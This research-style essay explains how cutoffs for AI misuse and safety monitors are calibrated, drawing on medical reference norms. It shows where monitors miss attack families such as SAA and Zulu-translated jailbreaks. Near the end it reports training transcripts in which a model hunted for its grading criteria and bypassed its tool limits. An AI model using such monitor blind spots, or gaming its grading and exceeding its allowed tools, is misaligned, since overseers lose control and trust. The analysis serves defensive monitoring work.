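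Part of the explanation is that Dolly prompts were also among MTK's stored examples and the probe's training examples. New Dolly prompts therefore looked especially familiar and scored low, which lowered the cutoff. This overlap can't fully explain the result, because the detector that measures only surprising text stores no examples, and its false-positive rate still rose to between 12% and 17%. Real users' prompts are probably also messier than curated ones.

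The curated baseline also made detection look better than it was. On Vicuna, the linear probe caught 76.5% of attacks with the curated baseline's cutoff, but only 40.3% with a cutoff that held the false-positive rate near 5%. Some attack families score so close to the cutoff that a small difference between two baselines can decide whether the monitor catches the whole family. One example is SAA, a published attack that wraps a harmful request in a template and adds a meaningless suffix. With the ToxicChat cutoff on Llama-2, MTK had a false-positive rate of 5.4% and caught 11.4% of SAA attacks. With a slightly lower cutoff and a false-positive rate of 7.6%, it would have caught all of them.

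### When the baseline is part of the score

For some detectors, a population enters the calculation before anyone sets a cutoff. MTK stores 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts. At each layer, it ranks them all by their distance from the new prompt and works out the average rank of the *k* nearest harmless ones:

*r* = (*k* + 1)/2 + (1/*k*) Σⱼ *m*ⱼ

Here *m*ⱼ is the number of malicious examples that are closer than the *j*-th nearest harmless one. With *k* = 3 and no malicious examples nearby, *r* is 2. If the three counts are 0, 1 and 1, *r* rises to about 2.67. A second algorithm then looks for prompts whose pattern of ranks across the layers is unusual compared with that of harmless prompts. MTK's score is therefore already relative to one population before the cutoff makes the alarm relative to another.

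To test how much the stored examples matter, Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the malicious ones with SAA-style prompts that were not in the test set, then reset the cutoff for 5% false positives. On Llama-3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. When they used 200 ordinary malicious prompts instead, as a control, detection of SAA stayed at 0.2%. On Mistral, the SAA-style prompts reduced detection of SAA from 43.8% to 32.4% and average detection of the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%.

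Random choice of the stored examples could matter as much as deliberate choice. When the team redrew Mistral's stored examples and kept the test prompts fixed, detection of SAA ranged from 0% to 100%. Two operators could therefore run the same detector on the same model, both with a 5% false-positive rate, and catch quite different attacks. Anyone who documents a cutoff for such a detector should also document its stored examples. A plain linear probe doesn't use stored examples, but its weights depend on the training texts, so it probably has a milder version of the same problem.

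### Long prompts and mixed sources

Kramár and colleagues found a much larger gap between short and long prompts. At the same cutoff, their probe that took maxima flagged 82.14% of very long harmless prompts but only 1.12% of short harmless coding prompts. They made the long prompts by adding whole code repositories to short, harmless coding questions, which brought the average length to over 900,000 tokens.

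When a prompt's score is the maximum over its tokens, the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of tokens, as it does with the number of steps in a task. If token scores were independent, a 1.12% chance for a 1,000-token prompt would grow to over 99.9% for a 900,000-token prompt. The real figure was lower, perhaps because the scores of neighbouring tokens tend to be correlated. The team set its cutoff on validation data that contained no long prompts, so it could not have seen this problem in its baseline.

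The probe that the team selected nearly removed the problem by averaging over windows of ten tokens before taking the maximum. It flagged 0.7% of the short prompts and 1.23% of the long ones. The team mostly avoided training on long prompts because it raised the cost of training 22-fold. Scoring a few hundred long harmless prompts to check a cutoff should cost much less, and it seems essential for any monitor that takes maxima.

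A baseline can also contain every kind of text and still hide large differences among them. The cyber-misuse monitor that Alfano and colleagues built at the AI company Reflection AI has cutoffs set on a mixture of four sources. At the 5% setting, it flagged 5.44% of harmless test transcripts overall, close to the target. The separate sources looked different:

| Source of the transcripts | Harmless transcripts flagged | Harmful transcripts detected |
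|---|---|---|
| The team's own automated attack campaign | 2.48% | 97.8% |
| Deployment data | 6.93% | 92.5% |
| Gray Swan, a vendor of agent transcripts | 19.30% | 89.8% |
| Handshake, a vendor of single-turn chats | 9.64% | 98.1% |

The Gray Swan rate is very uncertain, because the published percentages fit 11 alarms among only 57 harmless transcripts. The deployment figure is more certain and more worrying. At the same cutoffs, the monitor raised more false alarms and caught fewer attacks on deployment data than on data from the team's own campaign. A better baseline can't fix both problems, because the monitor separates harmful from harmless traffic less well in deployment. Raising the cutoffs would reduce the false alarms but miss even more attacks.

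One way to limit false positives on every source is to compute a cutoff for each and use the highest. *WoE Wrote It?* tries this with four sources of unmarked text. The highest cutoff kept the false-positive rate near 1% on each source and reduced detection only slightly. The source with the highest cutoff varied between runs, so no one could have picked it in advance. But this method lets the most unusual source set the cutoff for everyone. In Reflection AI's case, that source might have been Gray Swan, and a few dozen transcripts would have determined how sensitive the monitor was for all users.

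### A percentile of a mixture

Percentiles are even harder to interpret when researchers build a population to be varied. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied how chat models drift from their usual helpful persona. They asked models to answer the same questions both as themselves and as hundreds of characters, including bards, ghosts and consultants. They then subtracted the average activation for the characters from the average for the ordinary Assistant to get a direction. A response's position along this direction shows how Assistant-like the model is at that moment.

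The team then set a floor at the 25th percentile of 912,000 responses and pushed any activation that fell below it back up. Those responses mixed the Assistant with all the characters, and the average Assistant response was itself at about the 25th percentile, surprisingly low for an axis named after the Assistant. In a baseline of Assistant responses alone, the same floor would be near the middle, so an operator who used it as an alarm threshold could flag about half of all ordinary responses. Adding more ghost characters or removing the consultant characters would also move the 25th percentile, even if the Assistant's behavior stayed the same.

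None of this undermines the floor, because the team chose the 25th percentile after testing four percentiles and finding that it gave the best trade-off. With well-chosen layers, it cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability. The percentile is therefore only a label for a floor justified on absolute grounds, by its measured effects.

### Healthy children or actual children

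Doctors who measure children have to choose between a vetted baseline and an actual one. Berkley (2019), in *Measuring growth*, distinguishes references, which describe how children usually grow, from standards, which prescribe how they should grow. The 2000 growth charts from the CDC, the American public-health agency, are a reference. The World Health Organization's (WHO) 2006 charts for children under five are a standard, because they describe healthy children in good conditions. According to *Challenges in Use of Adolescent Anthropometry for Understanding the Burden of Malnutrition*, a WHO committee held in 1995 that a difference from a reference has no meaning in itself, while a standard "involves a value judgement".

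If a baseline population has been vetted so that every member is healthy, the cutoff should be a more extreme percentile, because even the members at the edges are healthy. CDC's *Assessing Growth Using the WHO Growth Charts* makes this point about children's growth. According to *A science impact framework to measure impact beyond journal metrics*, American doctors use the WHO charts for children under two and screen for growth problems at the 2.3rd and 97.7th percentiles. On CDC's 2000 charts, the usual upper limit for body mass index is the 95th percentile.

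The descriptive charts are partly vetted as well. American children had become heavier by the 1988–94 survey, and CDC left that survey's weights for children aged six and over out of the charts. Including them would have raised the 95th percentile, so fewer children would have counted as obese. CDC's *Prevalence of Overweight Among Children and Adolescents* put 11% of the children in that survey above the "95th percentile", and the share rose to about 16% by 1999–2002. The agency had in effect chosen the earlier children as the norm. This was sensible, because a chart that was updated as children got heavier would have been useless for detecting the rise in obesity, but it was a judgement about health, which the word "percentile" conceals.

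A standard can be based on a vetted, healthy population that still differs from the people doctors measure against it. Khadilkar (2013) warns in *The growing controversy about growth charts* that the WHO charts probably label too many Asian children as stunted or underweight, because Asian children are still thinner and lighter. The Dolly prompts in Tehabsim and colleagues' experiments were likewise harmless but not much like real users' prompts. For most monitors, the better baseline is probably live traffic with the harmful cases removed, as long as reviewers can find them.

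### Separate norms for subgroups

Texts in one language, on one subject or of one length may score high for reasons that have nothing to do with harm. An operator can then give each group its own cutoff, at the same percentile of that group's harmless texts, which equalises the false-positive rates. Alfano and colleagues did something like this for the two sides of a conversation, with one cutoff for users' requests and another for the model's replies, because harmless requests and harmless replies had different ranges of scores. At the 5% setting, the monitor flagged 10.5% of harmless passages in requests and 10.9% in replies. (Both figures are above 5% because the target applied to whole harmless transcripts, and these passages include harmless parts of harmful ones.)

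A group's scores may be high for a bad reason, and a norm based on that group would then hide the problem. People in medicine have argued for decades about this risk in norms that depend on race.

Psychologists who test memory and reasoning usually compare a patient with people of similar age, sex and education, and some also match for race. They match because test scores reflect schooling and background as well as disease. *Ethnoracial disparities in cognition are associated with multiple socioeconomic status-stress pathways* argues that Black Americans can be wrongly diagnosed with impairment if testers don't allow for these differences. In *Comparison of Urban versus Industry Normative Values*, city high-school athletes scored below the publisher's norms on a concussion test, so a player who has fully recovered might still look injured. Matched norms can also reveal more disease. *Generating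 fair, reliable, and accurate neuropsychological test norms for people with HIV* built norms from healthy South African adults. With these norms, people with HIV did significantly worse than healthy people on 14 of 16 measures, compared with 9 under the test publishers' American norms.

The case against adjusting is that it can hide real illness as well as remove bias. Thomas, Cook and colleagues (2019), in *ACTUARIAL CRITERIA FOR MCI DIAGNOSIS IN ACTIVE*, applied two sets of norms to 2,763 people. Adjusting for race reduced the share of Black participants classed as probably having mild cognitive impairment from 42.3% to 34.9%. The study doesn't show whether the people who dropped out of that category were healthy. In the settlement over concussions in American football, race-based norms meant that a Black player had to score lower than a white one to count as impaired. *Neuropsychological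 test performance of former American football players* recounts that the league stopped using these norms to decide compensation. Venkatachalapathy and Smith (2025), in *Does Demographic Normalisation Improve the Accuracy of the MoCA and the MMSE*, extend the worry to age, sex and education. These are risk factors for dementia, so correcting for them may remove some of the signal that a doctor is looking for.

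The dispute over lung tests has gone further because researchers could check the norms against later health. Spirometry measures how much air a person can blow out and how fast, and doctors compare the result with a predicted value. For years the prediction took race into account. *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* explains that in 2023 the American Thoracic Society advised against this and recommended a single equation, a weighted average of the old race-specific ones. Among the patients in *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation*, the change raised the number of Black people classed as having restricted lungs by nearly 40%.

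Critics of the change fear overdiagnosis. *Research race-specific reference values and lung function impairment, breathlessness and prognosis* estimates that an equation based on white people would class almost 40% of African American adults as having reduced lung function. Some of them could lose access to surgery, or to jobs that require a minimum result. In *Reply to Cooper and Stanojevic*, Wallbanks (2026) accepts that the old equations have a racist history but asks whether doctors are ready to ignore variation related to ancestry. *Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations* found that equations fit the measurements less well without race, which is a statistical argument for including it.

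But a better fit shows only that race helps to predict how much air people blow out. Later health is better evidence of whether lower values are harmless. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* followed patients at one hospital centre whose category changed when the race-neutral equation replaced the race-specific one. Black patients who moved from normal to abnormal later had much the same course as Black patients who were abnormal under both equations. White patients who moved to normal resembled those who had been normal all along. In two groups of smokers, *Race-Specific Spirometry Equations Do Not Improve Models of Dyspnea* found that race-specific equations were no better at tracking breathlessness or lung damage on scans. On this evidence, the race-neutral equation detects disease at least as well, though a healthy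 person can still lose a job over a low score.

Separate norms carry an extra risk for monitors because attackers can change language to avoid detection, unlike patients, who can't change race to pass a test. Translation into Zulu was one of the twelve attack families that Tehabsim and colleagues tested. With one cutoff for all languages, MTK caught 75% of the Zulu attacks on Llama-3. Suppose an operator responded to many Zulu alarms by moving the cutoff for that language to the 95th percentile of all Zulu traffic. If four-fifths of that traffic were attacks, the new cutoff could catch at most about 6% of them.

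The lung studies suggest a direct check. Before the operator adopts a group's special norm, reviewers can read a sample of the texts it would let through, which are those that score above the common cutoff but below the group's own. If nearly all are harmless, the group's high scores are probably a quirk of the monitor. *Beyond the cut-off*, on dementia screening, similarly accepts some adjustments for education if their effects on both kinds of error are public, but favors a better test. If a probe scores Zulu text too high, adding Zulu training data is probably better than setting a separate Zulu cutoff.

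### Harmful cases hidden in the baseline

Harmful texts in a baseline tend to take the places at the top, and so push the cutoff up. If an operator sets the cutoff so that a share α of the baseline exceeds it, and a share ε of the baseline is harmful, then

(1 − ε)*F* + ε*D* = α, so *F* = (α − ε*D*)/(1 − ε)

where *F* is the false-positive rate and *D* is the detection rate on the harmful texts. Suppose the cutoff is at the 99th percentile of live traffic, 0.5% of the traffic is harmful, and 80% of the harmful texts exceed the cutoff. They take up 0.4 of the available 1 percentage point, and the false-positive rate is only about 0.6%. That may sound like good news, but the operator was willing to accept 1% and is missing attacks that a lower cutoff would catch. It gets worse when harm is more common. If 2% of the traffic is harmful, the top 1% has room for only half of it, so the detection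 rate can't exceed 50% even if the monitor ranks every text perfectly.

Experiments in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) follow this pattern closely. The target false-positive rate was 3%:

| Share of the baseline that is contaminated | False-positive rate | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 36.8% |
| 3% | 2.0% | 31.8% |
| 5% | 1.6% | 29.0% |

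The formula gives false-positive rates of 2.7%, 2.1% and 1.6%. With 5% contamination, an ideal method that removed exactly the right cases would have detected about 40%.

Discarding the highest-scoring part of the baseline also removes harmless texts with high scores, and in the same experiments it raised the false-positive rate to 5.4%. Keeping only a small, fully checked baseline was safe but detected less than leaving the baseline as it was. The best practical method was to have people label the most suspicious cases and remove only the contaminated ones. At 5% contamination, this raised the detection rate to about 35% and kept the false-positive rate at 2.2%, below the target. For a monitor, reviewers should therefore read the highest-scoring texts in the baseline before anyone computes a percentile from it.

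Some hidden cases come to light only later. *Normative data and change scores on the CERAD Word List* reports that people whom specialists had diagnosed with mild cognitive impairment scored only 0.12 standard deviations below average on a standard word-memory test, measured against earlier norms. The earlier norm group may have included people with early, undiagnosed disease, and the researchers built new norms from clearly unimpaired people. An operator could likewise remove chats from accounts it later banned for misuse.

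Labels don't fully solve the problem, because labellers miss harm too. Alfano and colleagues' monitor flagged 0.80% of the passages in wholly harmless transcripts, but 21.0% of the passages labelled harmless in harmful transcripts. When the team read the flagged passages from the harmful transcripts, many seemed to contain harm that the automated labeller had missed. Including those passages in a baseline of text labelled harmless would have raised the cutoff and made the monitor less sensitive.

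## Setting a cutoff from the baseline's distribution

After reviewers have cleaned a baseline of harmless texts, the operator decides what counts as one alarm unit, such as a token or a whole chat. The operator then gives each unit in the baseline a single score, sorts the scores, and sets the cutoff near the top. A false-positive rate that is low per token can still flag too many harmless chats, because each chat contains many tokens. A small baseline also has too few scores to support a very low false-positive rate.

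### One score for each alarm unit

Let *p* be the probability that a single harmless token triggers an alarm. The token stays quiet with probability 1 − *p*. If the tokens are independent, all *n* tokens in a passage stay quiet with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A rate of 1% per token sounds strict, but over 100 tokens the formula gives 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

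The scores of neighbouring tokens tend to be correlated, though, and Gao shows that without independence the false-positive rate *R* for the whole passage can lie anywhere in this range:

*p* ≤ *R* ≤ min(1, *np*)

*R*, the share of passages with at least one alarm, equals the per-token alarm rate *p* if the tokens of a passage always trigger alarms together. It rises to *np*, where *n* is the number of tokens per passage, if no passage contains more than one alarm. With 100 tokens at 1% each, *R* can be anywhere from 1% to 100%. Testing more individual tokens doesn't narrow this range, because it only makes the estimate of *p* more precise.

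The upper limit allows a cautious design. If the operator sets the false-positive rate per token at 0.01%, a passage of 100 tokens can't have a false-positive rate above 1%, however the tokens are related. This requires a very high cutoff, though, and if alarms tend to cluster, the cutoff is much stricter than it needs to be to keep the passage's rate below 1%.

It is better to measure the rate for whole units directly. The operator scores each baseline unit by its highest token score, or by its highest window average if the monitor averages over windows of tokens, and sets the cutoff at a percentile of these maxima. A unit triggers an alarm exactly when its maximum reaches the cutoff, so the percentile already accounts for length and any correlation between tokens. This works only if the baseline units are about as long as the live ones, which is why Kramár and colleagues' cutoff failed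 on very long prompts.

For an AI agent, the choice of unit is less obvious. Some systems retry failed tasks, so a reviewer might see one alarm per attempt or one for the whole set of attempts. Gao's main analysis of one test treats ten attempts at the same task as a single unit. If a task includes both harmless and harmful attempts, Gao counts it on both sides, so its highest-scoring harmless attempt can add a false alarm and its highest-scoring harmful attempt can add a detection. When Gao regrouped the same data and reset the cutoffs, a comparison monitor that read only the visible text caught 5 of 14 harmful units with one attempt per unit, but 2 of 38 with ten. These counts are small, but an operator who tests single attempts and then deploys on a system that retries has not measured how the monitor will perform there.

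### Counting down from the top

When each unit has one score, the simplest norm-referenced cutoff is a percentile of the baseline sample, also called an empirical quantile. For a false-positive rate of 1% and a baseline of 1,000 harmless units, the operator might set the cutoff just above the tenth-highest score. Nine units would then trigger an alarm, a rate of 0.9%.

The flag rate in the baseline describes only that sample, but the operator wants to limit the rate among all harmless units. A baseline that happens to contain few high scorers will give a cutoff that is too low. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) reports simulations in which matching the target rate on the sample did not ensure a high probability that the true rate stayed below the target.

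The size of the risk is easy to work out. Suppose the operator puts the cutoff just above the *r*-th highest of *m* baseline scores. The true false-positive rate is above the target α only if fewer than *r* of the baseline units came from the top α of the harmless population. For independent units with no tied scores, that number follows a binomial distribution, so

Pr(true rate > α) = Pr(Binomial(*m*, α) ≤ *r* − 1)

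If the cutoff is the tenth-highest of 1,000 baseline scores, there is a 46% chance that the true flag rate on the baseline distribution exceeds the 1% target. The risk falls to 6.6% with the sixth-highest score and 2.9% with the fifth-highest. An operator who wants 95% confidence of staying within the target would need to use the fifth-highest.

Gao applies this rule to activation monitors, choosing the largest *r* that keeps the risk below a limit δ, usually 5%. Gao states the rule with a beta distribution, which gives the same numbers. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) describes the same method for classifiers of any kind, under the name "umbrella algorithm". Statisticians call a sorted score an order statistic, so this is an order-statistic guarantee. It is useful because it makes no assumption about the shape of the scores' distribution.

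### How many harmless units it takes

The highest cutoff that a baseline can justify in this way is just above its top score. This cutoff is too low only if all *m* units missed the top α of the population, which has probability (1 − α)ᵐ. Requiring that probability to be at most δ gives a minimum size for the baseline:

*m* ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

| Highest false-positive rate allowed | Harmless units needed for 95% confidence |
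|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

For low target false-positive rates, the minimum number of harmless chats needed to certify a cutoff is roughly three divided by the target rate. A monitor run on millions of chats may need a rate of 0.1% or less, which requires at least about 3,000 harmless chats.

A baseline larger than the minimum is better, because a small one forces the operator to set a higher cutoff than the target requires. With 299 units and a 1% target, the cutoff is above the top score and the true false-positive rate averages only 0.33%, so the monitor misses attacks that a lower cutoff would have caught while still meeting the target. With 1,000 units, the cutoff is above the fifth-highest score and the average rate is 0.5%. With 10,000, it is above the 84th-highest and the average is 0.84%. More units bring the true rate closer to the target,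 but they don't help a probe that can't separate harmful from harmless texts. Gao notes that 59 units are enough to set a cutoff but provide no information about detection.

The units also have to be independent. Three hundred chats from ten heavy users carry less information than 300 chats from 300 users. Similarly, ten attempts at one task are closer to one unit than to ten. Copying or lightly rewording harmless chats to reach 299 adds no information.

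The guarantee applies to each cutoff separately. If an operator sets separate cutoffs for ten languages, each with 95% confidence, the chance that at least one is too low could be as high as 50%. To have 95% confidence in all ten at once, the operator can divide the 5% risk equally among them, which raises the minimum sample for a 1% rate from 299 to 528 harmless units in each language. The same applies to a cutoff reset every month.

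All of this assumes that live harmless traffic comes from the same population as the baseline. When it doesn't, the guarantee fails without warning. In one of Gao's four tests, a cutoff certified for a 10% false-positive rate flagged almost 19% of harmless units.

### The highest score ever seen

If an operator skips the calculation and always puts the cutoff just above the baseline's highest score, the false-positive rate depends on the size of the baseline. It averages 1/(*m* + 1) for a baseline of *m* units, which is 1% for 99 units and 0.01% for 9,999. An operator who keeps adding harmless chats will therefore keep raising the cutoff and making the monitor less sensitive, perhaps without noticing. A single harmful text that reviewers missed can also set the cutoff, since it is likely to have the highest score. With a cutoff just above the 84th-highest of 10,000 scores, the same mistake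 would move it by one place.

### Ties and too little data

The guarantee covers only alarms strictly above the chosen baseline score, so flagging scores equal to it can exceed the target false-positive rate when many units share that score. If a probe's logistic output is rounded to two decimal places, 40 of 1,000 harmless units might score exactly 1.00, which makes the fifth-highest score 1.00 as well. A monitor that flags scores of 1.00 then has a false-positive rate of about 4%, four times the target. A monitor that flags only scores above 1.00 meets the target but never raises an alarm, because 1.00 is the highest possible score. The operator can usually avoid the problem by using the raw score from before the logistic function or by keeping more decimal places.

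Sparse features produce worse ties, at zero. If a feature stays at zero throughout 99.5% of transcripts, its 99th percentile is zero. A rule that flags scores at or above that percentile would flag every transcript, while a rule that flags only scores above it would flag 0.5%. Gao's code originally flagged ties, but Gao later corrected it. The correction changed no results because no test score equaled its cutoff.

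When a baseline is too small for the target false-positive rate, Gao recommends setting the cutoff at infinity and reporting that the monitor abstained. One of Gao's tests had only 23 harmless units for setting a cutoff, and even a 10% rate requires at least 29. The monitor therefore raised no alarms, and Gao reports an abstention instead of a false-positive rate of zero. This seems right, since reporting "0% false positives" would make the monitor look accurate when it was effectively switched off.

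An operator in that position can collect more data or accept a weaker guarantee. With 23 units and a cutoff above the top score, the operator can certify a rate of 12.2% at 95% confidence, or 10% at 91% confidence. The operator could also drop the cutoff and use the scores only to decide which transcripts people read first. Counting steps instead of tasks would give a larger sample size, but it wouldn't be valid because steps within a task are not independent.

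### Means and standard deviations

A different rule puts the cutoff at the baseline's mean plus *k* standard deviations:

cutoff = μ + *k*σ

A cutoff set *k* standard deviations above the baseline's mean requires only the baseline's mean and standard deviation. If the baseline follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), *k* determines the false-positive rate, which is 1% for *k* = 2.33 and 0.13% for *k* = 3.

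Sparse-autoencoder features have a strength of zero on nearly all texts and a long tail of larger values on the rest, so a bell curve describes them poorly. Suppose a feature is inactive in 98% of harmless texts and has an exponentially distributed strength, averaging 1, in the other 2%. Its mean is 0.02 and its standard deviation is about 0.2, so a cutoff three standard deviations above the mean is about 0.62. The feature exceeds that in 1.1% of harmless texts, eight times the 0.13% that a bell curve predicts. Other distributions can have an even larger share above the cutoff, up to a limit of 1/(1 + *k*²) for a cutoff *k* standard deviations above the mean, which is 10% for *k* = 3. A few extreme scores in the baseline can also inflate the standard deviation and raise the cutoff, but they would hardly change a percentile.

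In *LLMSymGuard*, Aswal and Hudelot (2025) compared this rule with cutoffs based on percentiles and on the highest strength seen. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a small Llama model, kept 134 features that seemed to track meaningful concepts, and gave each feature its own cutoff. Of the five ways they tried to combine the features, the strictest blocked a prompt if any feature exceeded its cutoff on any token. At its best setting, 3.5 standard deviations above the mean, it blocked 92.8% of harmful test prompts and 91.2% of harmless ones.

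Skewed features probably contributed to that result, but the number of chances for a false alarm could explain much of it. With 134 features, a 30-token prompt has 4,020 chances to trigger an alarm. Even if every feature followed a bell curve and exceeded its cutoff only 0.023% of the time, 4,020 independent chances would be enough to block 61% of harmless prompts. Requiring eight features to exceed cutoffs of 2.5 standard deviations on the same token reduced the false-positive rate to 21.6% and still caught 78.8% of harmful prompts.

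The standard-deviation rule gave the best results for four of the five combinations, so it can work on features. The fifth combination required all 134 features to fire and never blocked anything. But Aswal and Hudelot searched over several values of *k* and reported the one with the largest gap between detection and false positives. This made *k* a tuning parameter, and the justification for the cutoff came from the labelled prompts. They also computed the means and standard deviations on an unusual baseline of 1,500 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, so a score 3 standard deviations above the mean was high for a harmful prompt. An operator with only harmless texts, and no labels to tune *k*, would do better with a percentile.

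### Distance from everything normal

So far the score has measured a named property, such as harmful intent. An operator can also ask how far a text's activations are from those of the whole baseline, without naming any concept. One common measure is the **Mahalanobis distance** *D*, which takes account of how the numbers in an activation usually vary together:

*D*² = (*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ)

Here *x* is the text's activation, μ is the baseline's average activation, and Σ is the baseline's covariance matrix, a table of how each pair of numbers varies together. Suppose an activation has two numbers, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. A text with activation (2, 2) has a distance of about 2.1, while one with activation (2, −2) has a distance of about 8.9. The second distance is larger because the two numbers normally rise and fall together, even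 though neither number is more extreme than in the first text.

For activations with 8,192 numbers, the covariance matrix Σ has about 33.6 million distinct entries. If the baseline has 8,192 texts or fewer, Σ has no inverse, so the distance formula can't be computed. Operators then have to compress the activations or simplify Σ first, and each method gives different distances.

An **isolation forest** does not need the matrix. It picks one of the numbers in the activation at random, splits the baseline texts at a random value of that number, and splits each part again in the same way until every text is alone. It repeats this many times. Unusual texts end up alone after few splits. The usual score is 2^(−*h*/*c*), where *h* is a text's average number of splits and *c* is the average for a random sample of the same size. With 256 texts, *c* is about 10.2, so a text that takes 10.2 splits scores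 0.5 and one that takes 5 splits scores 0.71.

These methods might catch a kind of misuse that nobody thought to label, which a probe for a named harm can't reliably do. They also flag anything else that is rare, such as a chat in Icelandic or a page of knitting patterns, without showing the reviewer what to look for. A dangerous question written like ordinary chemistry homework could fall well within the normal range. These methods are probably better suited to choosing transcripts for people to read than to blocking answers.

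Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out that detectors trained only on clean data don't come with a false-positive rate or a cutoff. Their remedy is to train the detector on one part of the baseline and score the other part to learn how harmless texts score. The split is essential because texts the detector has already seen tend to look too normal, as the overlapping Dolly prompts did in Tehabsim and colleagues' experiments.

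### Conformal p-values

The scores from the second part of the baseline can turn any new score into a **conformal p-value**, which puts probes, features and distances on the same scale. For a monitor where high scores are suspicious, it is

*p* = (1 + number of baseline units that score at least as high) / (*n* + 1)

where *n* is the number of baseline units in the second part. If 4 of 999 baseline units score at least as high as a new chat, its p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005. The operator flags every chat with a p-value of α or less.

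If the new chat is harmless and comes from the same population as the baseline, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all *n* + 1 scores, so the chance that it lands in the top 1% is at most 1%. The extra 1 in the formula counts the new chat itself, so a p-value can't be lower than 1/(*n* + 1). An alarm at 1% therefore requires a baseline of at least 99 units.

This minimum of 99 is well below the 299 in the earlier table because the conformal guarantee is weaker. It holds only on average over all the baselines that different teams might have collected. With 99 units and a 1% target, 37% of teams would get a cutoff with a true false-positive rate above 1%. Bates and colleagues stress that this average may not reassure a company that has one expensive dataset and will use it for everything. If its baseline happens to produce a cutoff with too many false alarms, they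 continue for as long as the company keeps that cutoff. Bates and colleagues derive adjusted p-values that are valid for a chosen share of teams, such as 95%, at every cutoff at once, so an operator can look at the results before picking a cutoff without losing the guarantee. The adjustment makes p-values larger, so the monitor detects less.

A p-value of 0.005 means that about 0.5% of harmless chats would score at least as high. It isn't the chance that a chat is harmless, because if nobody is attacking the system, every chat with a p-value of 0.005 is harmless.

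### Testing many units against one baseline

All the p-values in a day's traffic come from the same baseline, so chance errors in that baseline affect them all. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats this dependence as the main difficulty in testing many units at once. The correlation between any two harmless units' p-values is only 1/(*n* + 2), but the effect accumulates over many units.

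Bates and colleagues show how quickly it does so with Fisher's test, a standard way to combine many p-values. An operator might use it to check whether a whole day's traffic looks abnormal, even if no single chat does. The test adds up −2 ln *p* over all the chats and compares the total with the value expected by chance. With 1,000 baseline units and 3,000 harmless chats, a test designed to give a false alarm on 5% of days would give one on about 20.5%. As the number of chats grows relative to the baseline, the false alarm rate approaches 50%. The operator would probably blame the traffic for false alarms caused by a slightly unrepresentative baseline.

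The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure works better. It aims to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. It sorts the day's *N* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th p-value is at most *kq*/*N*, where *q* is the false discovery rate that the operator will accept, and flags the first *k* units. Bates and colleagues prove that this limit holds on average with conformal p-values, even though those p-values depend on one another.

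The procedure can flag many chats on one day and none on another, which a fixed percentage can't do. But it needs a large baseline. With 999 baseline units, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001, so with 10,000 chats a day and *q* = 10%, the procedure flags either at least 100 chats or none. An attacker's single chat could never trigger it by itself. The procedure counts a flag as a false alarm only if the unit came from the baseline population, so a harmless text from another population, such as a new group of users, counts as a correct discovery.

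### Anthropic's 99th-percentile screen

Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview describes the steps behind its 99th-percentile screen of training transcripts. Researchers first listed concerning concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour, distress, and reward hacking (getting a high score on a task without really doing it). An automated system then wrote pairs of texts with and without each concept and used them to find matching sparse-autoencoder features. The researchers added other features they had noticed while reading individual transcripts.

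They then sampled transcripts from training at intervals and recorded each feature's maximum strength in each transcript. They flagged a transcript if a feature's maximum was in the 99th percentile of transcript maxima in a calibration set, which served as the baseline. A system built on Claude grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups where a feature was active for a mundane reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing a villain's lines. It then filtered the remaining groups for worrying behaviour, and people read the worst of them.

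The report gives three examples. A "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched a computer's files for its grading criteria, which it eventually found. Features for stealthy investigation and for bypassing security were active when the model opened another program to run commands directly because it couldn't finish a browser task with its own tools. In the third, the model had to delete some files but lacked the tool because of a bug, so it emptied them instead. A feature for "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while it considered doing this.

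The 99th-percentile cutoffs can't have narrowed the set of transcripts as much as the figure suggests. If Anthropic monitored 50 independent features, each with its own cutoff, 39% of ordinary transcripts would have exceeded at least one. The true share could be anywhere from 1% to 50%, depending on how much the features overlap. Much of the selection must have happened in the later steps. The examples show that the screen can find behaviour worth knowing about, but not how much better it is than reading transcripts at random, which would require a comparison with transcripts below the cutoff.

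Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, published in May, describes the same screen. Distress features led reviewers to "answer thrashing", the model's repeated switching between candidate answers. Features for cheating and for awareness of tests led them to solutions built around one narrow test case. In June, for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic ran probes on every transcript during most of the later training and reviewed those it had "top-flagged", which sounds more like a ranking than a fixed percentile. By September, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, monitoring of the model's behaviour picked out the transcripts first, and a Claude-based investigator then examined the activations to see whether they explained the bad behaviour. Finding that behaviour therefore no longer depended on a percentile of activations.

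### The same share on every day

A cutoff set at a percentile of all traffic is a flawed alarm because it flags the same share of chats however many are attacks. If a service handles 100,000 chats a day and resets its cutoff every night to the 99th percentile of that day's scores, reviewers get 1,000 alarms every day. On a day with no attacks, all 1,000 are false. On a day with 5,000 attacks, at least 4,000 go unflagged, even if every alarm is real. Reviewers would notice the difference only after reading the transcripts.

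The number of alarms becomes informative if the operator sets the cutoff once and leaves it fixed. Suppose the cutoff is the 99th percentile of harmless chats and catches 80% of attacks. The quiet day still produces about 1,000 alarms, but the day with 5,000 attacks produces about 4,950. A jump of that size is evidence that something has changed, though the cause could equally be a popular new app that sends odd but innocent requests. The operator needs labels to determine which it is.

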